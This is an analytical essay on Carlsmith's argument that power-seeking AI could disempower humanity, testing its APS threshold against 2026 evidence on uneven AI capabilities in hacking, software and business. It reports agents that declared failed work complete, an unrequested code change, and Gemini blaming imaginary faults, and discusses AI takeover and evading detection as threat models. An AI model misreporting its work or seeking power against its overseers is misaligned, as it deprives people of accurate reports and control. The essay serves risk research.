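# Jagged Capabilities, Partial Agency and the Threshold for Dangerous AI Agents

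## The argument from power-seeking AI and the systems it is about

According to the argument from power-seeking AI, humanity could permanently lose control of its future to AI systems it builds. The argument starts from the observation that power, in the broad sense of money, computing resources, influence and the ability to keep operating, helps with almost any goal. A capable system that plans towards a goal its designers did not intend would therefore have a reason to gain power and to resist people who tried to take it back. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and put a probability on each. His premises concern systems above a threshold, meaning systems that surpass the best humans at something that brings power, plan as agents, and understand what power would do for them.

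GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how hard it can be to place a real system on one side of that line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, a grade above "High" in its scheme for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's own experts gave the model a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, but no advice. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

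The same model does much worse on long software projects. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 projects, each a series of 5 to 15 requests that build on code the model has already written. Astra passed 36.7% of the individual steps but completed only 6.9% of its attempts at whole projects. The best of the nine, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5%. Lack of time explains little of this. Across all nine models, only 12% of failed steps ran close to the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and named no problem with it.

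Neither result settles how Astra compares with people. OpenAI measured Astra's hacking mostly against its predecessor, while Carlsmith's standard is the best humans. Irregular, a security firm that also tested the model, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Human and AI-assisted teams competed directly in November 2025, ten months before Astra's release. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026), the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster than their rivals, but a human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Agents also show signs of broken continuity within hacking itself. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review of 111 studies in which agents lost track of credentials, sessions and routes between the stages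 of a simulated attack. In software, Zeng and colleagues had no human baseline. They also did not test each step from a correct starting point, so they cannot separate accumulated errors from the difficulty of the steps themselves.

Astra is still a fair example of the puzzle. It can work for more than a day towards one difficult goal in a field that confers power, but it rarely completes a long engineering project correctly. Whether Carlsmith's argument is about such a system depends on his definitions.

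### The six premises

Carlsmith chose 2070 as his date so that he and many of his readers could expect to see the claims confirmed or refuted in their own lifetimes; the reasoning does not depend on the year. By 2070, he argues:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
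4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow to the point where it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to human civilization.

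Premises 3 to 5 concern misaligned power-seeking, which is unintended power-seeking that comes from problems with the systems' objectives. This excludes ordinary malfunctions and cases where people use AI to seize power for themselves.

"APS" stands for Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware. A system has to meet all three conditions.

**Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, confer significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military or political strategy. He sets no minimum number of tasks. Many smaller systems working together can count as one system, but together they must automate the tasks almost fully.

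A system does **agentic planning** if it has objectives, uses models of the world to form plans that serve them, and carries those plans out. His main example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He allows any internal mechanism, as long as the system fits this pattern closely enough that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it does, and the system need not plan in all circumstances. The Go-playing program AlphaGo qualifies, but a thermostat does not, nor does a language model that writes a business plan on request without using the plan to choose its own actions.

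**Strategic awareness.** The system plans using models that represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. As a rough test, it could answer questions about as well as a human on topics such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo doesn't meet this condition because it models only the game of Go.

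### From premises to a probability

Carlsmith asks how likely each premise after the first is, *given that* all the earlier ones are true. This is a conditional probability, written P(A | B) and read as "the probability of A given B". It can differ greatly from the probability of A alone. In the software projects, for example, with the nine models pooled, agents passed about 35% of all steps, but 70.2% of the steps that came after a success and 14.1% of those that came after a failure. A prediction for the next step should therefore depend on whether the previous one succeeded.

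The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. For six premises the same rule gives a chain:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

Carlsmith assigned subjective probabilities, or credences, to the premises in the chain. The table adds their running product and a main reason to doubt each premise, taken from his discussion.

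| Premise | Credence | Product so far | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be slower than he expects |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Useful work may not need planning combined with strategic awareness |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way while people keep control of a system's circumstances |
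| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% | Earlier, smaller incidents may prompt an adequate response |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | A trillion dollars of damage is still very far from total loss of control |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The systems that took over might create a good future |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, including ones in which systems that fall short of APS seek power. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not update the six credences. The table therefore covers only his 2021 estimate, and readers cannot tell from it which premise he had come to find more likely. He calls the numbers unstable, and the result varies widely between his low and high inputs.

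Carlsmith's estimates depend on the conditions attached to them. In an appendix, he compresses the argument into three premises and drops the one about incentives. His credence that safe systems will be much harder to build then falls from 40% to 35%, because he expects that without strong incentives, fewer flawed systems would look attractive enough to deploy. Multiplying this by 65% for feasibility and 20% for catastrophe gives 4.6%, which he also rounds to 5%.

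Conditional estimates are also easy to get wrong. Carlsmith warns that people may not properly imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true, and so may treat the premises as less connected than they are. His 40% for permanent disempowerment, for instance, applies to a world where misaligned systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A reader who pictures today's world instead is estimating a different probability.

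### What the threshold is for

Carlsmith first uses the APS threshold to choose which systems deserve attention. He wants systems capable enough that the possibility that their power-seeking, in aggregate, could disempower nearly everyone would be worth taking seriously. Requiring planning and strategic awareness narrows the field further, to systems that could act on the fact that power is useful. A chess program can play far better than any person without raising this worry, because chess brings little power and the program has no model of anything beyond the game.

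The threshold also defines the event on which all the later premises depend. Without the 65% for feasibility, the other five credences multiply to 7.9%. That is Carlsmith's implied probability of catastrophe by 2070 given that APS systems become feasible by then, and each of the five credences is a judgement about a world in which they do. If Astra counts as an APS system, premise 1 is already true and its credence rises to 100%, so a reader who changed nothing else would move from 5.1% to 7.9%. If Astra does not count, the estimate stays at 5.1%, even though the system itself is the same in both cases. A careful reader would probably also revise the later credences on learning that so uneven a system qualifies, but the size of that revision is not obvious and cannot be derived from Carlsmith's figures.

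He acknowledges that his standard is imprecise and that the skills that bring real power can change as technology and society change. He accepts the imprecision because he thinks little in the discussion depends on the details, and he invites readers to substitute a sharper definition. The definition he prefers is a level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, though he does not think the danger requires that much. No system of 2026 comes near that level. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of evidence on human and machine performance, cites a success rate of only 12% for robots on real household tasks.

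Carlsmith also concedes that his capability threshold does not exactly separate dangerous systems from safe ones. He leans towards a threshold that is *necessary* for danger (no system is dangerous without meeting it) rather than *sufficient* (every system that meets it is dangerous). He deliberately sets the bar low enough to include weaker systems, some of which might pose little threat even in large numbers, and he asks readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities. He knows of no good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists. He does not treat his own as strictly necessary either, because he allows for power-seeking by systems below it. He also names muddled concepts about agency as one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

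These concessions matter little for choosing which systems to worry about. A filter that lets through some harmless cases is still useful, as a medical screening test is despite false alarms. The concessions are a bigger problem for the probability estimates, because if it is unclear whether APS systems exist, it is also unclear what someone is estimating when they estimate the chance of disaster given that such systems exist.

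### Uneven capability and partial agency

Two features of current systems cause this trouble, and the first is uneven capability. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, yet the model scored 78% on 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, below the mark that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing code to serve finished models. A threshold that refers to "some set of tasks" doesn't specify how weak a system can be at other tasks and still meet it.

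Partial agency concerns how far and how often a system plans. A system may pursue a goal through one stretch of work but not the next, or make a plan but fail to carry it out. It could be superhuman at every skill on Carlsmith's list and still plan only occasionally. Another system could pursue a single aim for months while being outstanding at one skill and mediocre at everything else.

Jagged capabilities and partial agency challenge different parts of the argument. Agency mainly affects whether a system would try to gain power, while capability mainly affects whether the attempt would succeed. Capability therefore matters more for the argument's step from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment.

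One observation can fall under either heading. In one of the software projects that Zeng and colleagues set, Astra upgraded a component without being asked, which changed how the program handled two web requests. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade, compared the program's behaviour with the original, noticed the difference and reversed the change. Astra's mistake might show a gap in engineering skill or a failure to keep to the task it had begun. Counting it under both headings would use the same evidence twice.

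## Jagged capability profiles and what they look like in 2026

A capability profile scores a system on a list of skills, comparing it on each skill with a chosen group of people. A profile is jagged if the system is far above this human baseline on some skills and far below it on others. A pocket calculator has a very jagged profile because it beats everyone at long division and can do almost nothing else. Two evaluators can draw different profiles of the same system if they choose different skills or different groups of people.

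### From a frontier to a profile

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), an experiment in which 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group did tasks that resembled their normal work. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting it. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time.

About half of the consultants worked on 18 product development tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle well. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and wrote better answers. The rest used interviews and company figures to try to solve a business problem that the researchers had chosen because they expected GPT-4 to do badly at it. Without AI, 84% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 71% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the guide, although the AI-assisted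 answers scored higher for coherence.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a frontier between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks where it makes their work worse. They called it jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on different sides. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal only in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026), and by then the word "jagged" had spread well beyond consulting. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the related phrase "jagged intelligence".

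The meaning of "jagged" has shifted. The consultants' scores measure how well people work *with* a model, and some of the errors came from people who trusted it too much. Carlsmith's argument is about what a system can do by itself, including when nobody is there to correct it, so a capability profile used for that argument has to score the system alone.

### Turning a profile into a number

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman et al., 2026), from a team at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure jaggedness that starts with a list of skills, and describes three ways to draw up that list. Evaluators can list ten to twenty cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, but a high score may not carry over to real work. They can list practical skills such as coding, but existing catalogues run from 232 work activities to about 14,000 skills, and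 any shorter selection is partly arbitrary. They can also list tasks people already use AI for, but this reveals a change only after it has happened.

Power-conferring skills are closest to the practical list and share its weakness, because Carlsmith's definition doesn't specify whether hacking counts as one skill or ten.

The next step is to put all the scores on one scale. For each task *i*, Morris and colleagues take the system's score *x*, subtract the average score μ of a human group, and divide by σ, the standard deviation of that group's scores, which measures how widely people differ:

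z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

A z-score of 2 means that the system is two standard deviations above the human average. Any value beyond a limit C, for example 3, is cut back to that limit so that one extreme result does not swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z_i − z̄)² ]

The worked example uses two of Google's models and two tests. The AIME is a mathematics contest for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

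| Test | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tests, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. It falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, while the average z-score rises from 0.49 to 1.38. The newer model is better and less jagged, mainly because it improved greatly on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about the models.

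The example also shows how much J and the average depend on the choice of tasks. If an evaluator added three more mathematics tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same z-score on each, then without any change in the model, its J would fall from 1.50 to 1.20 and its average would rise from 0.49 to 1.39.

The human baseline matters just as much. Morris and colleagues compare the models with experts on mathematics but with a broader group of people on the puzzles. If they had used ordinary adults for both, the mathematics score might well have reached the limit of 3, which would make Gemini 2.5 Pro look a third more jagged, with a J of 2.01.

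Carlsmith's baseline is harder to use than either of these because he compares systems with the *best* humans. If scores follow a bell curve, the best person in 10,000 is about 3.7 standard deviations above the average. With a limit of 3, a system slightly worse than that person would get the same score as one far beyond any human. An evaluator can raise the limit, but many tests have their own ceiling. The AIME has 15 questions and the best contestants answer all of them correctly, so no system can beat the best humans on it.

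J also omits what matters most for judging danger, which is how capable a system is and at what. A system that surpasses people by the same margin at everything has a J of zero. A system that excels at hacking but cannot draw could have the same J as one with the opposite profile. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses detail, and they offer J as a companion to the full profile. They are also unsure whether jaggedness makes a system safer. A very uneven system might depend on people where it is weak, but it might also pursue a narrow goal with great skill and little grasp of the consequences.

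### Ten cognitive domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores systems in ten domains drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on human ability tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system with 100 points counts as AGI.

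| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total score is more than twice GPT-4's, but its scores also vary more across the ten domains, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points compared with 2.7. This measure differs from J because the scores are not in units of human variation, but it changes in the opposite direction from the Gemini example. The measured trend in jaggedness can therefore depend on the method as well as on the models.

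Hendrycks and colleagues say that the equal weights are also a choice. They warn that the total can hide a serious weakness, since a system that scored 90 points but could not store new memories would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile.

For Carlsmith's question, the scale's more serious limitation is its ceiling. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics, and it would get the same marks if it were ten times better. The scale shows where a system falls short of an educated adult but not how far it exceeds one, whereas an APS system has to exceed the best humans at something. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they define "Cyberwarfare AI", which can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, as a separate category that might arrive before or after AGI.

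Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. A model that cannot store memories can reread a huge amount of text each time it works, and one with unreliable recall can search the web. They expect rereading to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Where it still works, though, a product built around a model can have a smoother profile than the model itself, so someone assessing a threat would want the profile of the whole product, including its tools.

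### Hacking in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack, using narrow tasks and larger simulations. Each narrow task covers a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes levels from novices with a technical background to experts with ten or more years in the field. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at this level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

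The simulations, known as cyber ranges, require a model to combine many skills in one attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment.

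These figures were soon out of date. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 reported in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing the full simulation, according to the account of AISI's results in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

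Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. Chance alone could explain the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview. The climb across several models in half a year is more convincing than any one comparison.

Test conditions also affect the profile. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, for each attempt at a range, and scores were still rising at that limit. On its narrow tasks, it allowed only 2.5 million to compare models over time. Within this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the cap. An apparent weakness can therefore result from the evaluator's limit on computing.

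The ranges are easier than real targets because they have no defenders and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, but that its tests cannot show how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some idea of how models perform on harder targets. In cooperation with OpenAI, Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges that involve real software and devices with no deliberately planted flaws. Irregular had grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

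| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were accurate at the extremes but not in between. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. This resembles Dell'Acqua and colleagues' finding that consultants' sense of a task's difficulty poorly predicted where GPT-4 would fail.

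Hacking involves several skills, and a model can be much better at some than at others. Irregular also ran 22 smaller challenges in three areas. Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% at evasion, so the newer model had barely improved. AISI's ranges don't test evasion, since nobody is watching the network. A profile with a single entry for hacking would obscure the gap between breaking in and staying hidden, and a system trying to keep power against human resistance would need to do both.

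None of these tests compares a model directly with the best human hackers. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and its 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is also an estimate. The results are good evidence that models can do much of what experienced professionals do. They can also do it cheaply. According to AISI, a full attempt at the range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, though neither model finished it.

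Low scores on the ranges are also ambiguous in another way. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI points out that a model could stall like this because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

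### Comparing hacking with other skills

A profile of power-conferring skills must cover more than hacking. Astra completed 6.9% of the long software projects that Zeng and colleagues set, far below its hacking scores, and its 78% on OpenAI's research bugs falls in between. But these are raw scores on tests of different difficulty, so they don't establish which skills are peaks or valleys. The software projects have no human baseline, so nobody can calculate Astra's z-score on them. If professional programmers completed 3% under the same conditions, Astra's 6.9% would be a peak.

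Sometimes the human baseline is obvious. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk by the policy researcher Helen Toner, describes an experiment in which Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in the company's office, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, gave customers a payment address that did not exist, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not checked what they cost. It also told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Most shopkeepers would have avoided these mistakes. They show how uneven AI models' business skills were in 2025, but a model from that year is a poor guide to what its successors can do.

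Toner's other business example shows how weakness in one skill can reduce performance in another. In a competition to sell merchandise online, Google's Gemini sold some, then wrote a blog post about technical faults that it said had held it back. According to an editor's note on the post, nearly all of the faults were imaginary, and Gemini had been clicking in the wrong places. A low sales score in this case would partly reflect Gemini's difficulty using a mouse.

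High scores can mislead too. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, gives several reasons. A model may have seen the test questions during training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended and much worse on later ones. A model may also depend on details that should not matter. Models did worse on simple arithmetic problems when researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the kiwis a boy had picked were smaller than average. Exams for humans also rest on assumptions that fail for machines, such as that the candidate has not memorised much of the internet.

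These objections are a good reason to distrust a high score on a published exam. They apply much less to Astra's discovery of new flaws in a widely used database system and a browser, because a model cannot memorise a flaw that nobody has published. The peak in hacking is therefore better supported than many peaks in academic subjects, although its exact height relative to the best humans is unknown.

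### Whether the unevenness will last

If jaggedness is temporary, a threshold that fits uneven systems badly may be a problem for only a few years. Toner argues that jaggedness could last much longer, and gives four main reasons.

1. Developers can train a model most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good.
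2. Some jobs come with all the information in writing, as a programming project does. Others depend on knowing which documents are out of date and whom to phone for an exception.
3. In some settings, such as a scientist's own research, nobody is trying to make the system fail. In others, such as military operations, an enemy has every reason to.
4. Physical work lags behind mental work, and many jobs that seem purely mental benefit from having done things by hand. Toner's example is an experienced laboratory scientist who advises a colleague by video call.

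Gans reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. He places all possible tasks along a line and scatters points of knowledge on it at random. At each point the system knows the right answer, and between two neighbouring points *a* and *b* it has to estimate. The expected squared error at a task *x* is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle, and it averages one sixth of the gap's length. If there are λ points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ long. But a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, because long gaps cover more of the line. The gap around a random task is therefore 2/λ long on average, so users experience twice the error they would in a gap of average length. Adding points shrinks every error but doesn't change this factor of two.

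Gans illustrates the point with a bridge that has alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans. Doubling the number of pillars shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the walk.

His result depends on scattering the knowledge at random, but developers can look for a model's weak points and train on them, much as engineers would put new pillars under the longest spans. Even if the relative unevenness persists, it may stop mattering. A walker who trusts any span of up to 6 metres would refuse the first bridge but could safely cross all of the second. If the human standard is fixed, a system's weakest skill can likewise surpass the best human while its skills remain just as uneven in relative terms.

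Those who expect jaggedness to disappear often argue that once AI systems can do AI research, they can find and remove their own remaining weaknesses. Toner grants that this might be right. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, on balance, but note that it need not hold back AI research, because much of the work in machine learning is engineering and a model that codes brilliantly could speed it up even if its ideas were mediocre. The argument that AI research will remove jaggedness is weakest where progress depends on slow interaction with the physical world, since faster research on models does not by itself give them years of laboratory experience.

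Weak spots have improved at very different speeds. In a single generation, Gemini went from well below the human average on ARC-AGI-1's puzzles to above it. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and GPT-5 scored 7. But both GPT models scored 0 for storing new memories, and Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection. Toner's first reason fits some of this pattern, because a computer can easily check the answer to a puzzle. It explains evasion less well, since a computer can also check whether an alarm went off. Her point about opponents may fit better, but two models from one company are too few to tell.

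Toner grants that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive before then. She is more interested in the order in which capabilities arrive and how long the gaps between them last. Cooling Tower was solved only a few weeks after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had failed on it. But if evasion stayed near 50% for years while other hacking skills improved, defenders would have a more lasting advantage over systems that can break into a network but cannot stay hidden.

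## Whether an uneven system counts as having advanced capability

A system that can break into a network but cannot stay hidden could still have advanced capability under Carlsmith's definition, because he requires superiority only on *some set of tasks*, and that set can leave out everything the system does badly. If superhuman hacking confers enough power by itself, a system that hacks better than anyone has advanced capability even if it can't run a shop.

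Carlsmith makes the same point when he discusses how AI systems might compete with people for power. He says these systems need not outperform humans in every strategically important area. He contrasts them with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that is far worse than people at several important things can still be an APS system, though not a superintelligence.

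Let q_i be a system's score on task i, where the best human scores 1. The system has advanced capability if, for some set of tasks S, q_i > 1 for every task in S and performing those tasks at that level confers significant power. The condition does not depend on scores outside S, so weakness on other tasks cannot disqualify a system. The hard part is deciding what counts as a task and which sets confer enough power.

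### Skills with many parts

Carlsmith also requires the system to automate the tasks almost fully. This matters because words like "research" and "hacking" cover many smaller tasks, and a system may be superhuman at most of them but unable to do the rest.

*The Shape of AI*, a One Useful Thing essay by Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consulting experiment, describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. This would traditionally take about 12 years of work. Cochrane reviews combine many medical studies to establish what is known about a treatment or disease. The model screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, yet a person still had to deal with them. GPT-4.1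 almost fully automated the reviews if the measure is the share of work it did correctly, but not if automation means completing them without a person.

Small gaps can matter a great deal when tasks depend on one another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution, which is between 0 and 1 in this model, measures how easily one task can replace another.

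Suppose the elasticity is one half. Research output is then the harmonic mean of the effort on each task, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/effort. Human researchers start with an effort of 1 on every task, so output is 1. AI then automates 90% of the tasks and does them at unlimited speed.

- If the humans keep the same effort on the remaining 10%, output rises to 1 / (0.1 × 1) = 10.
- If all the humans move to the remaining 10%, their effort on each of those tasks rises to 10, and output rises to 1 / (0.1 × 1/10) = 100.

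An AI system that made research a hundred times faster but still needed human researchers would give its owners an enormous advantage. By Carlsmith's standard, though, it would not have automated research, because progress would end if the humans stopped working. This stricter standard makes sense for an argument about systems that seek power against people's wishes, since people could stop this system by refusing to work with it.

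An evaluator can keep a system's gaps from disqualifying it by defining tasks more narrowly. Astra, which is much better at breaking into networks than at avoiding detection, comes closer to qualifying if breaking in counts as a separate task. If the tasks are narrow enough, almost any AI system is superhuman at something. GPT-4.1, for example, is superhuman at screening citations. But screening citations confers very little power by itself, and in general, the narrower the task, the harder it is to show that excelling at it confers power.

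### How much power is enough

Carlsmith does not say how much power counts as significant. A system that picked shares better than any investor could make billions of dollars, so it arguably fits his wording, but it fits his purpose less well because the world already has many billionaires and none has come close to disempowering everyone else.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, consider a model's whole capability profile. They would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities were sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, political strategy, weapons acquisition and long-term planning. They expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several of these together and call for research into which combinations are most dangerous.

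Nine capabilities make 511 possible combinations, but evaluators would need only a list of the smallest combinations sufficient for extreme harm, because adding another capability to one of these should not make it safe. Shevlane and colleagues do not provide such a list, and it would not settle Carlsmith's question. They count tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as extreme harm, and a system could cause either without being able to disempower humanity.

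Any such list would also go out of date. In the 1940s, a machine that calculated artillery tables faster than a roomful of people was a military asset. A pocket calculator can now do the same sums, but it gives its owner no real power. Carlsmith points out that a system skilled at hacking would have to overcome the defences of its own time, which other AI systems might help to run. The same hacking ability will bring less power if defenders use AI to find and repair flaws first, and more if factories, laboratories and weapons become more automated, because breaking into a computer will then give control over more of the physical world.

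A system could therefore gain or lose advanced capability without changing. Carlsmith's phrase "today's world" could mean the world of 2021, when he published the argument. That would keep the threshold fixed, but it would measure power under conditions that have since changed.

### Four ways to combine three skills

Disempowering humanity would probably take more than one skill. Carlsmith lists secrecy, hacking, money, computing power, human labour and social influence among the things that could help a power-seeking system. So whether an uneven system is capable enough depends on how its strengths and weaknesses combine.

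A hypothetical system is scored on three relevant skills, with the best human at each scoring 1.0. It scores 1.5 at hacking, 1.2 at persuasion and 0.3 at managing resources over several months, and it needs a combined score above 1.0 to count as having advanced capability. Four simple rules for combining the scores give very different answers, because each assumes something different about the world.

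| Rule | Calculation | Score | Result | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Highest score | 1.5 | Passes | One outstanding skill is enough |
| Mean | (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.3) / 3 | 1.0 | On the line | A strength makes up for an equally large weakness |
| Product | 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.3 | 0.54 | Fails | Each skill multiplies what the others achieve |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 0.3 | Fails | The weakest skill limits the whole |

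Carlsmith's definition is closest to the maximum, if the system's best skill confers enough power by itself. The maximum is the right rule when one success is enough. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical problem, which a single correct proof resolves however many attempts have failed. Similarly, a thief may need to get into only one of a thousand banks.

Judging a system by its weakest relevant capability suits a goal that fails if any part of it fails. A system running a secret operation for a year might need to stay hidden, keep its computers running and pay its bills throughout. Great skill at hacking would do little to make up for failing at any of these.

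The mean is the hardest to defend here, because it would let a hacking score of 3.0 fully make up for being unable to persuade anyone or manage anything.

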